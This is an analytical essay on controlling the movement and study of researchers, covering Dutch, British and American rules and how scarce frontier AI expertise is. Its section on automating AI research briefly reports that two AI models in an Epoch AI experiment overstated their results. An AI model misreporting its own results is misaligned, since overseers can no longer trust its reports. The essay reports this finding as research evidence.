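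Frazier's argument about quality is better supported. The authors with American experience averaged about twice as many citations as the authors as a whole in 2025. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper had spent their entire recorded careers in China, so the core of the team looks more international than the rest. But citations measure a researcher's published record, and nobody outside the company knows whose ideas were decisive. Also, some of the foreign experience was in countries other than the United States.

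I would also treat the affiliations with some care.

OpenAlex compiles its records largely automatically. It lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current American employers of DeepSeek authors, which suggests that it sometimes confuses people who share a name. Such errors would tend to add foreign affiliations, so the true number of authors with American experience may be lower.

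DeepSeek added well over a hundred authors in about a year, and one would not expect this of a company that depends on a skill hardly anyone has. The stable core of 31 authors fits the opposite view, that the project depends on a few people and the others are easier to replace.

### How many people could lead a frontier project

The most quoted estimate of that smaller group comes from David Luan, who in 2025 was head of Amazon's AGI research lab. When an interviewer asked how many people Luan would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model, Luan put the number at "sub-150". The interview is cited on If Anyone Builds It, a website that has a draft AI treaty and raises concerns about such people moving abroad. The estimate is one executive's opinion about whom to trust, and it may leave out capable people Luan had never met, especially in China.

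Insiders have badly misjudged how many people a capability depends on. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. He may have been right about the leading theorists, but MacKenzie and Spinardi show that the laboratory came to need thousands of other people.

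High pay shows that a skill is scarce now, but a restriction meant to last five years needs evidence that the skill will stay scarce. Frazier reports a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Meta offered many of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers seem to support Luan, but a company racing its competitors might pay that much to gain six months, even if it could train a replacement in a year.

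At the other end of the range, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says travel controls could come to cover several thousand researchers in the wider Chinese AI sector. It also says migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, but names no source. Even if the real fall is much smaller, American restrictions affect a shrinking share of important researchers. About 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and according to the Hoover Institution study, a longer stay in the United States did not make them more likely to remain there.

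### Whether AI research still depends on human experts

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If so, researchers may matter more than the debate over chips implies, because a country with fewer chips can catch up through the better ideas they produce. However, Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. An expert who moves to a laboratory without chips is therefore less useful there.

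Once a company publishes a method, others can use it without hiring its inventor. A restriction on people might still protect the ability to produce the next idea and to tell which experiments are worth running, which resembles the judgment of the weapons designers.

AI models are now taking over part of that work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, the models usually do at least as well as the skilled people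 METR tested.

Another METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

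METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports similar evidence from a small experiment. Researchers spent eight hours speeding up a training script with help from either a newer or an older Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight.

All of this concerns work that a computer can check, and models do much worse when the work requires deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the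 human method's gain, the other 2 percent, and both overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

These findings suggest that human experts are still a bottleneck in late 2026, but for less of the work than two years earlier. Laboratories can increasingly buy engineering skill, while the choice of research direction still depends on people. This could make a small group of people more important for a while, because each of them can direct a large amount of automated work, but that period could end quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research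 staff will probably arrive in 2027.

If they are right, restricting AI researchers would lose most of its point, because anyone who obtains a model's file also obtains its skill, and travel bans don't apply to files. Until then, the effect of restrictions depends on who has access to the best models. A leading company can replace some of its people with its own best models, whereas a restricted rival has to rely on public models or those it can build. Denial usually targets the rival, so its human experts may remain important for longer. But Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, which limits how long that difference could last.

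### Signs of a scarce skill

A judge who has to decide whether a person's knowledge is rare can ask the government for evidence on each of the following.

| What to look at | Suggests a scarce skill | Suggests a common skill |
|---|---|---|
| Training a capable newcomer | Takes years of work beside an expert | Takes a standard degree and some months of practice |
| Outsiders who follow the published method | Fail until they hire someone with experience | Succeed on their own |
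| The other country's recruitment | Seeks out particular people abroad | Fills the posts at home |
| Civilian work | Hardly anyone uses the skill | Whole industries use it |
| Equipment | Results depend on who operates it | A machine on the market does the job |
| Departure of a key person | Stopped or delayed earlier projects | Made little difference |
| AI models | Fail at the task even with time and money | Match skilled people at it |

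The best evidence is probably how outsiders fared when they tried to follow published instructions, because it does not depend on experts' views of their own importance. The government should also show that this particular person has the skill. A job title or former employer is weak evidence of that. Many staff in the bioweapons programmes, for example, knew only one step of a long process.

The evidence must also be recent. American laboratories took up to ten years to train a weapons designer, so a finding that designers are rare stays true for some time. But at METR's doubling rate, the length of tasks AI models can handle grows about tenfold in a year. A government that restricts an AI engineer because no model can do the same work would need to check within months whether that is still true.

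## Judging controls on what people may study

Controls on study affect people earlier than any other measure, usually before they know anything worth protecting. An official has to guess what a 23-year-old physics graduate will learn in the next two years, who will employ them afterwards, and whether the skill will still be scarce by then. Most experience with such guesses concerns Iran, and much of it goes back to a single sentence from December 2006.

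### What the Security Council asked for

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737* (2006) ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and barred other states from selling it the means to continue. Paragraph 17 deals with teaching, and the left-hand column quotes it in full.

| Wording | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| "Calls upon all States to exercise vigilance and prevent" | States disagree about whether this is an order |
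| "specialized teaching or training" | Basic courses are free, but the text sets no level or degree |
| "of Iranian nationals, within their territories or by their nationals," | The test is citizenship, and it also reaches a Dutch professor who teaches abroad |
| "of disciplines which would contribute to" | "Would" is a higher threshold than the "could" of paragraph 3, on goods |
| "Iran's proliferation sensitive nuclear activities and development of nuclear weapon delivery systems" | Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and missiles |

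Kerr, in *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran*, an article for the Arms Control Association, reports that a stricter draft of October 2006 prohibited such teaching outright and banned named Iranian officials from travelling. Russia found the drafts too broad. The Council adopted a compromise that called on states to prevent such teaching but did not require it, and states only had to report the officials' travel.

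UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the wording of each paragraph matters. The paragraphs on goods and money say the Council "decides", whereas paragraph 17, on teaching, uses "calls upon". The Council also told its sanctions committee to look into violations of eight paragraphs, but not paragraph 17. The UN library's summary of what the Council decided omits the teaching paragraph too.

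A state that let an Iranian study fluid dynamics probably did not breach the UN Charter, because paragraph 17 seems to urge states to act rather than oblige them to. There is a respectable argument that the paragraph is binding, since in 1971 the International Court of Justice treated a paragraph on Namibia as binding although the Council had only "called upon" states to act. But the Court advised studying the wording and the debates in each case, and here both suggest urging, since the Council used the stronger verb in the surrounding paragraphs and had removed a prohibition from the draft. States did have to report within 60 days on what they were doing about paragraph 17, because the Council "decided" that part. Paragraph 6, which is binding, also requires states to prevent the provision to Iran of training in how to make or use the prohibited equipment.

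For members of the European Union the question mattered less, because the EU copied the teaching clause into its own law in 2007.

### Snapback

The nuclear agreement of 2015 made the teaching clause inactive without abolishing it. The EU kept the clause in its sanctions decision but added an article that suspended it. UN Resolution 2231 included a mechanism known as *snapback*, which let a party to the agreement notify the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could bring the sanctions back alone by vetoing that vote.

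France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. The Security Council adopted no resolution to stop the process, and according to the European governments, six earlier resolutions, including 1737, came back into force in late September. The EU restored its own measures on 29 September.

Iran, Russia and China reject this. They argue that the three European states had broken the agreement themselves and had not properly used its dispute procedure, and that Resolution 2231 expired for good in October 2025. On the procedure, a text from the Council of the EU (2025) refers to a January 2020 letter from the three states' foreign ministers to the agreement's coordinator about Iran's compliance. No international court has ruled on whether a complaint more than five years old satisfies the procedure, so this remains a matter of opinion.

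A Dutch university can ignore the dispute over whether paragraph 17 is still in force, because EU and Dutch law bind it either way. A judge assessing whether the measure can achieve its aim should consider the dispute, because if Russia and China regard the paragraph as no longer in force, an Iranian student whom Delft turns away can apply to strong engineering schools in both countries.

### A Dutch ban by nationality

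The Netherlands has the best-documented *knowledge embargo*, because the government rewrote it several times and the courts struck down the original version.

| From | Who needed clearance | For what | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Iranian nationals | Nine fields of advanced study (and five nuclear sites, with no exemption) | Education minister |
| 2010 | Iranian nationals | The same nine fields | Education minister, with a stated risk test |
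| 2013 | Everyone | Six listed subjects, all at Delft | Education minister |
| 2019 | Everyone | Research related to missiles | The university, after advice from officials |
| 2026 | Everyone | Fourteen fields | Education minister |

*How to keep out foreign researchers?*, Slegers's investigation for the Dutch programme Argos, describes a letter in which two ministers asked universities for "great restraint" in admitting Iranians, though the ministers did not yet have a legal basis for this. The universities of Twente and Eindhoven responded by excluding all Iranian students, whatever their subject. Twente's reason was that it could not keep them out of open lectures.

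The official ban followed in July 2008. Under the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Wijziging Sanctieregeling Iran 2007* (2008), Iranian nationals could not enter five sites, including the research reactor at Delft and the nuclear power station at Borssele. They also needed an exemption for master's courses and research in nine fields, such as rocket fuel chemistry and vacuum technology. Teaching them without an exemption was a crime. The Dutch text lowered the Council's threshold from disciplines that "would" contribute to Iran's programme to training that "can" contribute.

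Many of the people affected also had Dutch nationality, and some were refugees from the Iranian government. In its explanation of the rule, the ministry admitted that Iran would not necessarily benefit from what such people learned, and offered the exemption as the remedy. The rule therefore put under suspicion a group that its makers knew was too large, and innocent people had to apply for an exemption.

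### The rulings of 2010 and 2012

A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor, all of Iranian origin, sued. In February 2010 the District Court in The Hague held that treating Iranians differently from everyone else was neither necessary nor justified for carrying out the resolution, and that it breached the civil rights treaty's ban on discrimination.

The government appealed, but also softened the rule. The new version, *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2010), published that July in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, dropped the ban on visiting sites as too remote from teaching. It stated that the minister would refuse an exemption only where the risk from that individual was unacceptably high, and it confirmed a right of appeal. These were real improvements, but a Dutch-Iranian refugee still needed permission for a course that a Russian could join without it.

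The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in April 2011. According to the claimants' press release, *Gerechtshof*, the judges found the exclusion ineffective and discriminatory, and thought that a state with secrets to protect should take measures that apply to everyone. They also accepted that the stigma had reduced the claimants' chances of an academic post. The foreign minister replied to parliament that the ruling covered only the people who had sued (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2011). The ministry kept applying the rule to all other Iranians.

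The state argued at the Supreme Court that the distinction by nationality came directly from Resolution 1737. This argument has some support in the text, since paragraph 17 names "Iranian nationals". Article 103 of the UN Charter provided a further argument, because under it obligations from the Charter prevail over those from other treaties.

The Supreme Court ruled against the state in December 2012. DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* reports that the judges held that a state can comply with the UN sanctions without separating Iranians from others. The claim that this was impossible was "unconvincing" because other countries had managed it. The Court also held that Dutch judges may fully review whether national measures respect fundamental rights, even when those measures carry out a Security Council obligation.

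Busstra (2014), in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*, criticises this last step. The Supreme Court followed the European judgments in *Kadi*, on the freezing of a suspect's assets, and *Nada*, on a Swiss travel restriction. Busstra thinks it did so too easily and without reasoning of its own, although the Dutch legal tradition, which gives international law direct effect, might have led to a different conclusion. Busstra worked at the foreign ministry, which had lost the case, but the objection is to the reasoning. The Council only called on states to prevent certain teaching and left the method open, so there was arguably no conflict for Article 103 to resolve. The point about Article 103 would be hard to avoid if the Council had plainly ordered states to exclude Iranians.

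Treaty drafters can learn from this that a clause naming a nationality does not protect the government that applies it, at least where the government could have achieved the same end neutrally.

By May 2013 officials had received 13 requests for an exemption, according to the education minister's figures in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jasper van Dijk (SP) en Van Meenen (D66)* (2013). Four applicants turned out not to need one, two got one and seven did not. The minister saw no reason for an apology or compensation. The figures leave out everyone whom a university had already turned away and everyone who never applied, which was probably the larger group.

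### The permit for everyone

In November 2013 the government removed nationality from the rule. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013) required anyone, including Dutch citizens, to have a permit to study or do research in a sensitive subject. To limit the burden, the ministry cut the list to six items, all at Delft University of Technology: reactor physics, the working of the reactor hall, hypersonic aerodynamics, guidance and navigation systems, re-entry technology and a student rocket project.

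This was probably the best of the Dutch versions. Students could see from the list whether the rule affected them, and the subjects were obviously connected with bombs and missiles. But a general ban on passing on such knowledge, backed by criminal penalties, still applied to all other subjects and to private companies, so a cautious lecturer whose course was not listed could not assume it was allowed. The rule also did little to control the teaching of the same skills at other universities, because none of their courses were listed.

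After the EU suspended its teaching clause, the Dutch government looked for another basis for screening students. In March 2019 foreign minister Stef Blok announced on television that the Netherlands would screen students from Iran with immediate effect, then assured critics that the screening would cover all nationalities. Blok himself said the intelligence services had given no reason for concern at that time about knowledge leaking to Iran.

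The legal argument relied on export law. EU sanctions forbade "technical assistance" to Iran's missile programme, and the European Commission agreed that higher education and applied research could count as such assistance, case by case. Officials began screening that year, but the Staatscourant did not publish the formal basis for it, the *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 2 juni 2023* (2023), until more than four years after the announcement. Because of this delay, the restriction does poorly on the first question on the checklist.

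One sensible feature of the screening was that it exempted master's students until they started their research project, on the grounds that what they learn before then is available in open sources. This follows the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge almost exactly.

### How a neutral rule came to exclude Iranians

The 2019 rule treated all nationalities alike, but in practice it still shut Iranians out. Slegers found that Iranian researchers waited more than nine months to hear whether they could stay. Some lost contracts because of the delay. The long waits also discouraged professors who led listed research groups from hiring Iranians. Ton van den Boogaard, who studies the mechanics of solids at Twente, described hiring an Iranian as an "objective risk", because a vacancy might stay open for most of a year. Scientists at Delft, Twente and Eindhoven said they would no longer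 hire Iranians.

Each group leader avoided the applicants the ministry seemed likely to examine longest, though no official had ordered this. A court that looked only at the text of the rule would have found nothing wrong with it.

Universities overreacted again in 2020, when the foreign ministry warned them against working with nine Iranian institutions on the EU sanctions list. These included a military university, but also Sharif University, where many of Iran's best engineers train. Twente and Eindhoven extended the warning to anyone who had ever studied at one of the nine. A doctoral candidate at Delft learned just before her thesis defence that the university was ending the collaboration. The following summer, Twente narrowed its policy to people with current ties or military research.

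Scientists also disputed the list of fields. Antonis Vakis, who studies friction at the University of Groningen and works on an offshore energy device, has written to the education ministry since 2020 asking it to take the group off the list. Slegers reports that the ministry did not answer.

These drawbacks can be weighed against how many people the screening stops. *Fifteen rejections due to risk of leaking sensitive information*, an article in Delft's university newspaper, Delta, reports that institutions applied for clearance for over 2,000 people in five years. Officials refused two and gave a warning about 13 more, less than one percent in all. Perhaps hardly anyone dangerous applied, or the screening scared such people away, or officials failed to recognise them. A government that wants to defend the scheme would need evidence that it scared dangerous people away, and none has appeared.

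### Fourteen fields

When the UN sanctions returned, the Netherlands had to revive its embargo. The new rule, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026), took effect in March. It again requires people of every nationality to get a permit, but exempts bachelor's courses. The minister must grant the permit unless the risk is unacceptably great.

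The rule fixes an important fault in the 2019 system, which left universities outside Delft to decide based on non-binding advice. The minister now decides each case. An applicant can object to the decision within six weeks, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *How do I apply for an exemption from the knowledge embargo?*. The rule also spares people whom officials had already assessed.

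But it is far broader than the 2013 list. It replaces "re-entry technology" with entries such as advanced physics (which appears twice), advanced materials science, advanced electrical engineering, and "advanced computer simulation and related computer science". The last could cover a weather model, a computer game or much of machine learning. According to the explanatory note, the general ban also covers fields that are not listed.

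In practice the scope seems narrower. The Government of the Netherlands' *Do I need an exemption from the knowledge embargo?* lists specific research groups and student projects at five universities, such as microturbines at Delft and aluminium structures at Eindhoven. It names no AI group. A student who finds this web page probably need not worry, but officials can add to the list far more easily than they can amend a regulation. The Human Rights Committee's demand for precise criteria applies to the law itself, which uses the imprecise term "advanced physics".

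When officials assess individual applicants, they ask them to cover their passport photograph, and use details such as name and birthplace only to judge whether they have a personal, academic or professional network in Iran. But nearly every Iranian has a personal network there. Unless officials look for something more specific, such as a relative in the missile programme or a scholarship from a military university, individual assessment will bring back the distinction that the Supreme Court rejected.

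### Why the Dutch dropped a wider screening plan

Sanctions on Iran gave the Netherlands no basis for screening researchers from China, which was a bigger concern by the 2020s. The previous cabinet therefore drafted a general screening law. DutchNews' *Universities warn student screening will hurt their reputation* (2025) reports that the law would have covered master's students and researchers in 115 fields, including generative AI, genetic modification and hydrogen.

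The government expected to screen about 8,000 people a year. Checking only those from outside the EU would have been cheaper, but ministers feared this would be discriminatory, so they included everyone. TU Delft calculated that it alone would have to submit at least 3,500 cases a year, each with a wait of four weeks and possibly four more. It expected candidates to choose universities or companies elsewhere.

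DutchNews' *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped* (2026) reports that education minister Rianne Letschert dropped the plan in June 2026 after experts advised that it failed on effectiveness, feasibility and proportionality. Letschert is working on a narrower version and has given universities €80 million over five years for their own precautions.

Leaving the matter to universities also has drawbacks. According to the same report, universities already cancel hundreds of placements a year as too risky. That is many times more than the 15 adverse results that the state's screening produced in five years, though the universities also look at risks from China. Someone a university rejects may not know that security was the reason, whereas a person refused by a ministry receives a decision and can object to it.

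### The British scheme

The United Kingdom combines all three ways of selecting people. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, certain foreigners need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa for sensitive postgraduate study. Since 2021 the scheme has covered researchers as well as students. Citizens of the EU and of several allied countries, including the United States, Japan and Australia, are exempt. Everyone else needs a certificate if their subject is on a list that covers much of physics, engineering and computer science. Officials then assess each applicant and project, so a student who changes topic may have to apply again.

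Such a scheme can change quickly even if its basic design stays the same. According to figures the Guardian obtained in 2023, the Foreign Office refused 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. The extension to researchers explains some of the increase, and a harder British line on China probably explains much of the rest. The figures do not show how many of the 1,104 would have passed on anything useful.

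The Foreign Office tells applicants to allow at least 30 working days, and longer in the busy months before the academic year, which can be enough to make them miss the start of a course. A refused applicant can ask for a review, but the same department carries it out, and refusal letters usually give little detail to contest. Unlike the Dutch permit, the British certificate exempts the country's own citizens and those of its allies, because it operates at the border, where states have the most freedom to distinguish between nationalities. The exemption means it misses any British or American citizen who would work for a hostile programme. The certificate still affects many more people than the Dutch permit. In 2022 the Foreign Office refused more than twice as many people as applied for Dutch clearance in an average year.

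### The American rule and open research

American export law restricts access to particular technologies rather than to courses. Under the deemed export rule, a university may need a licence before it gives a foreign student access to controlled technology, depending on the student's country. The Commerce Department uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Iranian-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Holders of a US green card are exempt. The Dutch ban of 2008, by contrast, covered people who held Dutch passports.

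Most university work escapes the rule through the *fundamental research exclusion*. A compliance officer can apply it in roughly this order:

1. Is the information already public, or part of an ordinary course in the university's catalogue? Then the export rules do not apply.
2. Does it result from research that the university means to publish, and have the researchers accepted no restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons? Then it is also free.
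3. Did a company or agency hand over controlled information for use in the project? That information stays controlled, even if the results are free.
4. For whatever is left, does the control list require a licence for this person's country?

The second step often decides the matter. If a sponsor may veto publication, the project loses the exclusion, and a foreign student may need a licence to join it. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009 under the parallel rules for military technology for giving two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to data from an Air Force drone project.

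The exclusion is by far the mildest of these designs for students, and it has a sound basis because there is little point in keeping students from results that anyone can read. But a doctoral student who spends five years in an open laboratory also picks up tacit knowledge. American law does not restrict most of that transfer, and the government relies on visa decisions to stop the people it worries about. A private AI company that keeps its methods secret cannot use the exclusion, though it needs a licence only for technology on the control list.

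### Selecting by nationality, field or individual risk

The table applies the checklist to each way of selecting people, except for the question about the aim, which all three can pass.

| Question | By nationality | By field | By individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the law precise? | Yes, a passport settles it | Only if the list names subjects as narrowly as the Dutch one of 2013 | Only if it defines the risk and the evidence |
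| Can it work? | Poorly, as it catches exiles and misses recruits with other passports | If the knowledge is rare and not in textbooks | If officials can recognise the risk |
| Is there a milder way? | Yes, assessing the person | Often, by covering only the research stage | Sometimes, by keeping the person off one project |
| What does it cost people? | A closed career and a stigma | Delay for everyone in the field | Loss of privacy, and delay |
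| Does it discriminate? | Openly | In practice, if employers avoid people who face long checks | Yes, if any contact with a country counts as a risk |
| Can the person answer it? | Hardly, as nothing they say changes their nationality | They can dispute the listing, if someone replies | Only if they learn the reasons |

Selection by individual risk is the best approach, but screening large numbers of people for something rare produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 8,000 people, suppose 20 would pass on dangerous knowledge. Suppose the screening identifies 80 percent of them and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the others, which would be very accurate for a questionnaire and an internet search. It would flag 16 dangerous people and about 160 harmless ones, and miss four dangerous people. If officials refused everyone flagged, about ten in eleven refusals would be of harmless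 people.

Waiting adds up as well. If each of the 8,000 waits four weeks, they lose more than 600 years between them, every year. (Many will have other things to do in the meantime, so the real loss is smaller.)

The remedy is to screen fewer people. A government can limit screening to skills that outsiders cannot get from publications, and then to the stage where students begin research. The Dutch applied the first limit in 2013 and the second in 2019, but never combined them in one rule. Once both limits are in place, officials should assess the remaining applicants individually for specific links to a weapons programme, with a deadline after which the applicant may start. Without a deadline, professors will again avoid the applicants who wait longest. The government should also publish refusals and waiting times by nationality, since a neutrally worded rule can hide discriminatory results.

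Even a narrow list needs regular revision, and the Dutch government has been slow to change its rules. It took almost a year to replace a rule that the country's highest court had condemned, and more than four years to give the 2019 screening a legal basis. Reactor physics changes slowly enough for a list to remain useful despite such delays, but a list of sensitive subjects in AI could be out of date before the first students it affected had finished their degrees.

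## Judging visa bans and refusals of entry

Visa bans affect only foreigners, who have much weaker rights at the border than citizens. A Dutch permit requirement, by contrast, can also stop a Dutch citizen from joining a research group. Some visa bans list people by name. Others exclude everyone who has studied or worked at certain institutions, or everyone of a certain nationality, sometimes only in certain fields.

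### Bans on named people

The UN sanctions on Iran list 43 people, including nuclear scientists, military commanders and managers of missile companies. In 2008 the Security Council banned some of them from travelling, and in 2010 it extended the ban to the rest. The snapback of UN sanctions revived the bans. A UN committee can permit a trip on humanitarian grounds, including religious duties, and no state has to turn away its own citizens. The EU keeps its own, longer list.

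Banning named people does well on most of the checklist. The list shows whom the ban covers, each entry gives a reason, and nobody is banned just for having the same nationality as a suspect. People on the EU list can also sue. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ruling in favour of Fereydoun Mahmoudian, whose company the EU had accused of equipping the enrichment site at Fordow, because the governments had produced no evidence. People on the UN's Iran list have no equivalent court and can only submit a removal request to an office in New York, which passes it on.

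The weak point is suitability. By the time a scientist is prominent enough to be listed, they already have the knowledge, so a travel ban can stop them only from learning more, recruiting or buying equipment abroad. A public list may also endanger the people on it. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, whom the Security Council listed in 2007 as senior defence ministry scientists, both later died in attacks. (Nothing suggests that the killers needed the list to find them.)

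### Bans by nationality and field

Section 501 of the US Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 requires officials to refuse a visa to any Iranian citizen who wants to study for a career in Iran's energy sector, or in nuclear science, nuclear engineering or a related field there. Officials must therefore base the decision on nationality, field and a guess about the applicant's future. The energy sector has little to do with weapons, but Congress also wanted to reduce Iran's oil income, which is economic pressure rather than technology denial in the usual sense.

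Refusing visas based on a guess about future work puts honest applicants in an awkward position. To get a student visa, they normally have to show that they intend to go home afterwards. An Iranian petroleum engineer therefore has to convince the same officer both that they will return to Iran and that they won't work in its largest industry.

Universities overreacted to visa restrictions too. In February 2015 the University of Massachusetts Amherst, citing section 501, said it would stop admitting Iranians to several graduate programmes in science and engineering. It reversed the decision within about a week, after the State Department explained that consular officers judged each applicant individually.

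Since June 2025 a much wider ban has made section 501 almost irrelevant. Proclamation 10949, published with the Federal Register's *Proclamation 10948* (2025) on Harvard University, suspended entry for nationals of twelve countries, including Iran. In January 2026 the number of countries under full or partial limits rose to 39. The title of Proclamation 10949 refers to terrorists and public safety, and protecting technology is not its stated purpose. Anyone who defends it on that ground would have to explain why it keeps out Iranian historians as well as physicists.

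### Proclamation 10043, step by step

The best example of a ban by institution is the Trump administration's *Proclamation 10043* (2020). It rests on section 212(f) of the immigration act, which lets a president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose entry would harm US interests. An applicant or adviser can work through it in this order:

1. Is the applicant a Chinese national without a US green card? Anyone else is free of the ban, and so is a Chinese national married to a US citizen or green card holder.
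2. Is the visa an F visa, for students, or a J visa, for exchange visitors, including many researchers? Work visas are not covered.
3. Is it for undergraduate study? Then the ban does not apply.
4. Has the applicant ever studied, worked or done research at a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, or done research on its behalf? Does such an entity fund them now? If all the answers are no, they are free to apply.
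5. Would the field of study contribute nothing to military-civil fusion? Then the applicant is exempt, whatever their background.
6. Do officials see a national interest, or a benefit to law enforcement, in letting this person in? They can then make an exception.

*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of joining civilian and military research. The proclamation defines it as action by or for the Chinese state to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the military. It does not define "implements" or "supports", and it names no universities or fields. The fourth step has no time limit, so someone who left a listed university in 2008 and has designed washing machines since then is still covered if they apply for an engineering doctorate in 2026.

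*Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that US agencies define military-civil fusion quite differently. The State Department's definition covers any technology accessible to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction. In 2018, some Chinese government researchers complained that China lacked a clear definition too.

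The one real advantage of vagueness is that China cannot help its people avoid a list it has never seen. But honest applicants cannot see the list either, and the text would fall far short of the precise criteria required for an exit ban.

The Secretary of State, in practice a consular officer, decides with "sole discretion". The proclamation's final clause rules out any right that an applicant could enforce in court. Refusal letters typically cite the proclamation without naming the institution or field behind the refusal, so an applicant whom the officer has mistaken for someone else does not know what to correct. Applicants can apply again, but nobody independent reviews the refusal. Many applicants wait through a long background check before they get a decision. AAU, which represents large research universities, and about 40 other associations wrote to the State Department about reports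 that officials were applying the rule very broadly and holding up students' careers.

Sahar Fahimian's case is an example of slightly stronger protection for applicants. Fahimian, an Iranian with a master's degree from Sharif University, had a scholarship for a doctorate in computer security at Darmstadt when Germany refused a visa in 2013. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that Germany could treat the link to Sharif as a danger, but that it had to give reasons, and that a German court had to check whether the facts supported them. The ruling did not guarantee Fahimian a visa, but it made it possible to contest the reasons for the refusal.

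The exemption for undergraduates is sensible, since they mostly learn what is in textbooks. But a student who takes a bachelor's degree in the United States and stays for a doctorate may never have attended a Chinese university, so a government willing to wait could get around the restriction by sending students at 18.

### How many students each definition catches

Because the government never published its criteria, Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated the effect of several plausible ones. They started with eleven civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. Seven of them are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which train many engineers for China's arms industry.

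| If the ban covers | It would affect |
|---|---|
| Graduates of the eleven universities who go straight to the United States | About 2,850 a year |
| The same, plus people with a later link through a job, funding or another university | Probably 3,000 to 5,000 a year |
| Graduates of five more universities whose end use of American goods the Commerce Department could not verify | About 870 more a year |
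| Graduates of China's elite universities as well | Plausibly more than half of new Chinese doctoral students |
| Every Chinese graduate student in science and engineering, as Senator Tom Cotton has proposed | About 18,700 new students a year |

The first figure comes from the universities' own reports on where their 2019 graduates went, with averages filling the gaps. The second is a low-confidence estimate, though it matches what unnamed officials told reporters in 2020. The estimate includes people who never apply because they expect a refusal, which may be one reason recorded refusals are fewer, at nearly 2,000 in fiscal year 2021.

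Officials said the proclamation affected about 1 percent of Chinese students. They divided new refusals by the number of Chinese students already enrolled, including undergraduates. The same 3,000 to 5,000 people amount to 16 to 27 percent of new graduate students in science and engineering.

According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, about three-quarters of the people barred would be master's students. Master's students spend a year or two mostly in classes, so the ban mainly affects the graduate students who would take home the least tacit knowledge. Only 10 percent of the Chinese students who earned American doctorates in 2017 had undergraduate degrees from the eleven universities.

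### From 2020 to late 2026

The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first four months of the proclamation. A revoked visa doesn't by itself end a student's right to stay, but the student cannot come back after a trip home. The proclamation has no end date, and the Biden administration continued to enforce it, according to Law and Border, an immigration law firm's website.

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or "studying in critical fields", and examine all new Chinese applicants more closely. The National Law Review's *State Department Issues ‘Put America First, Not China’ Visa Statement* (2025) prints the full two-sentence statement. The next day, Boston University told students in *US DOS Announces Additional Vetting of Visas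 for Chinese Students* (2025) that the department had not explained what a critical field was or how it would choose people. About 277,000 Chinese students were in the United States at the time.

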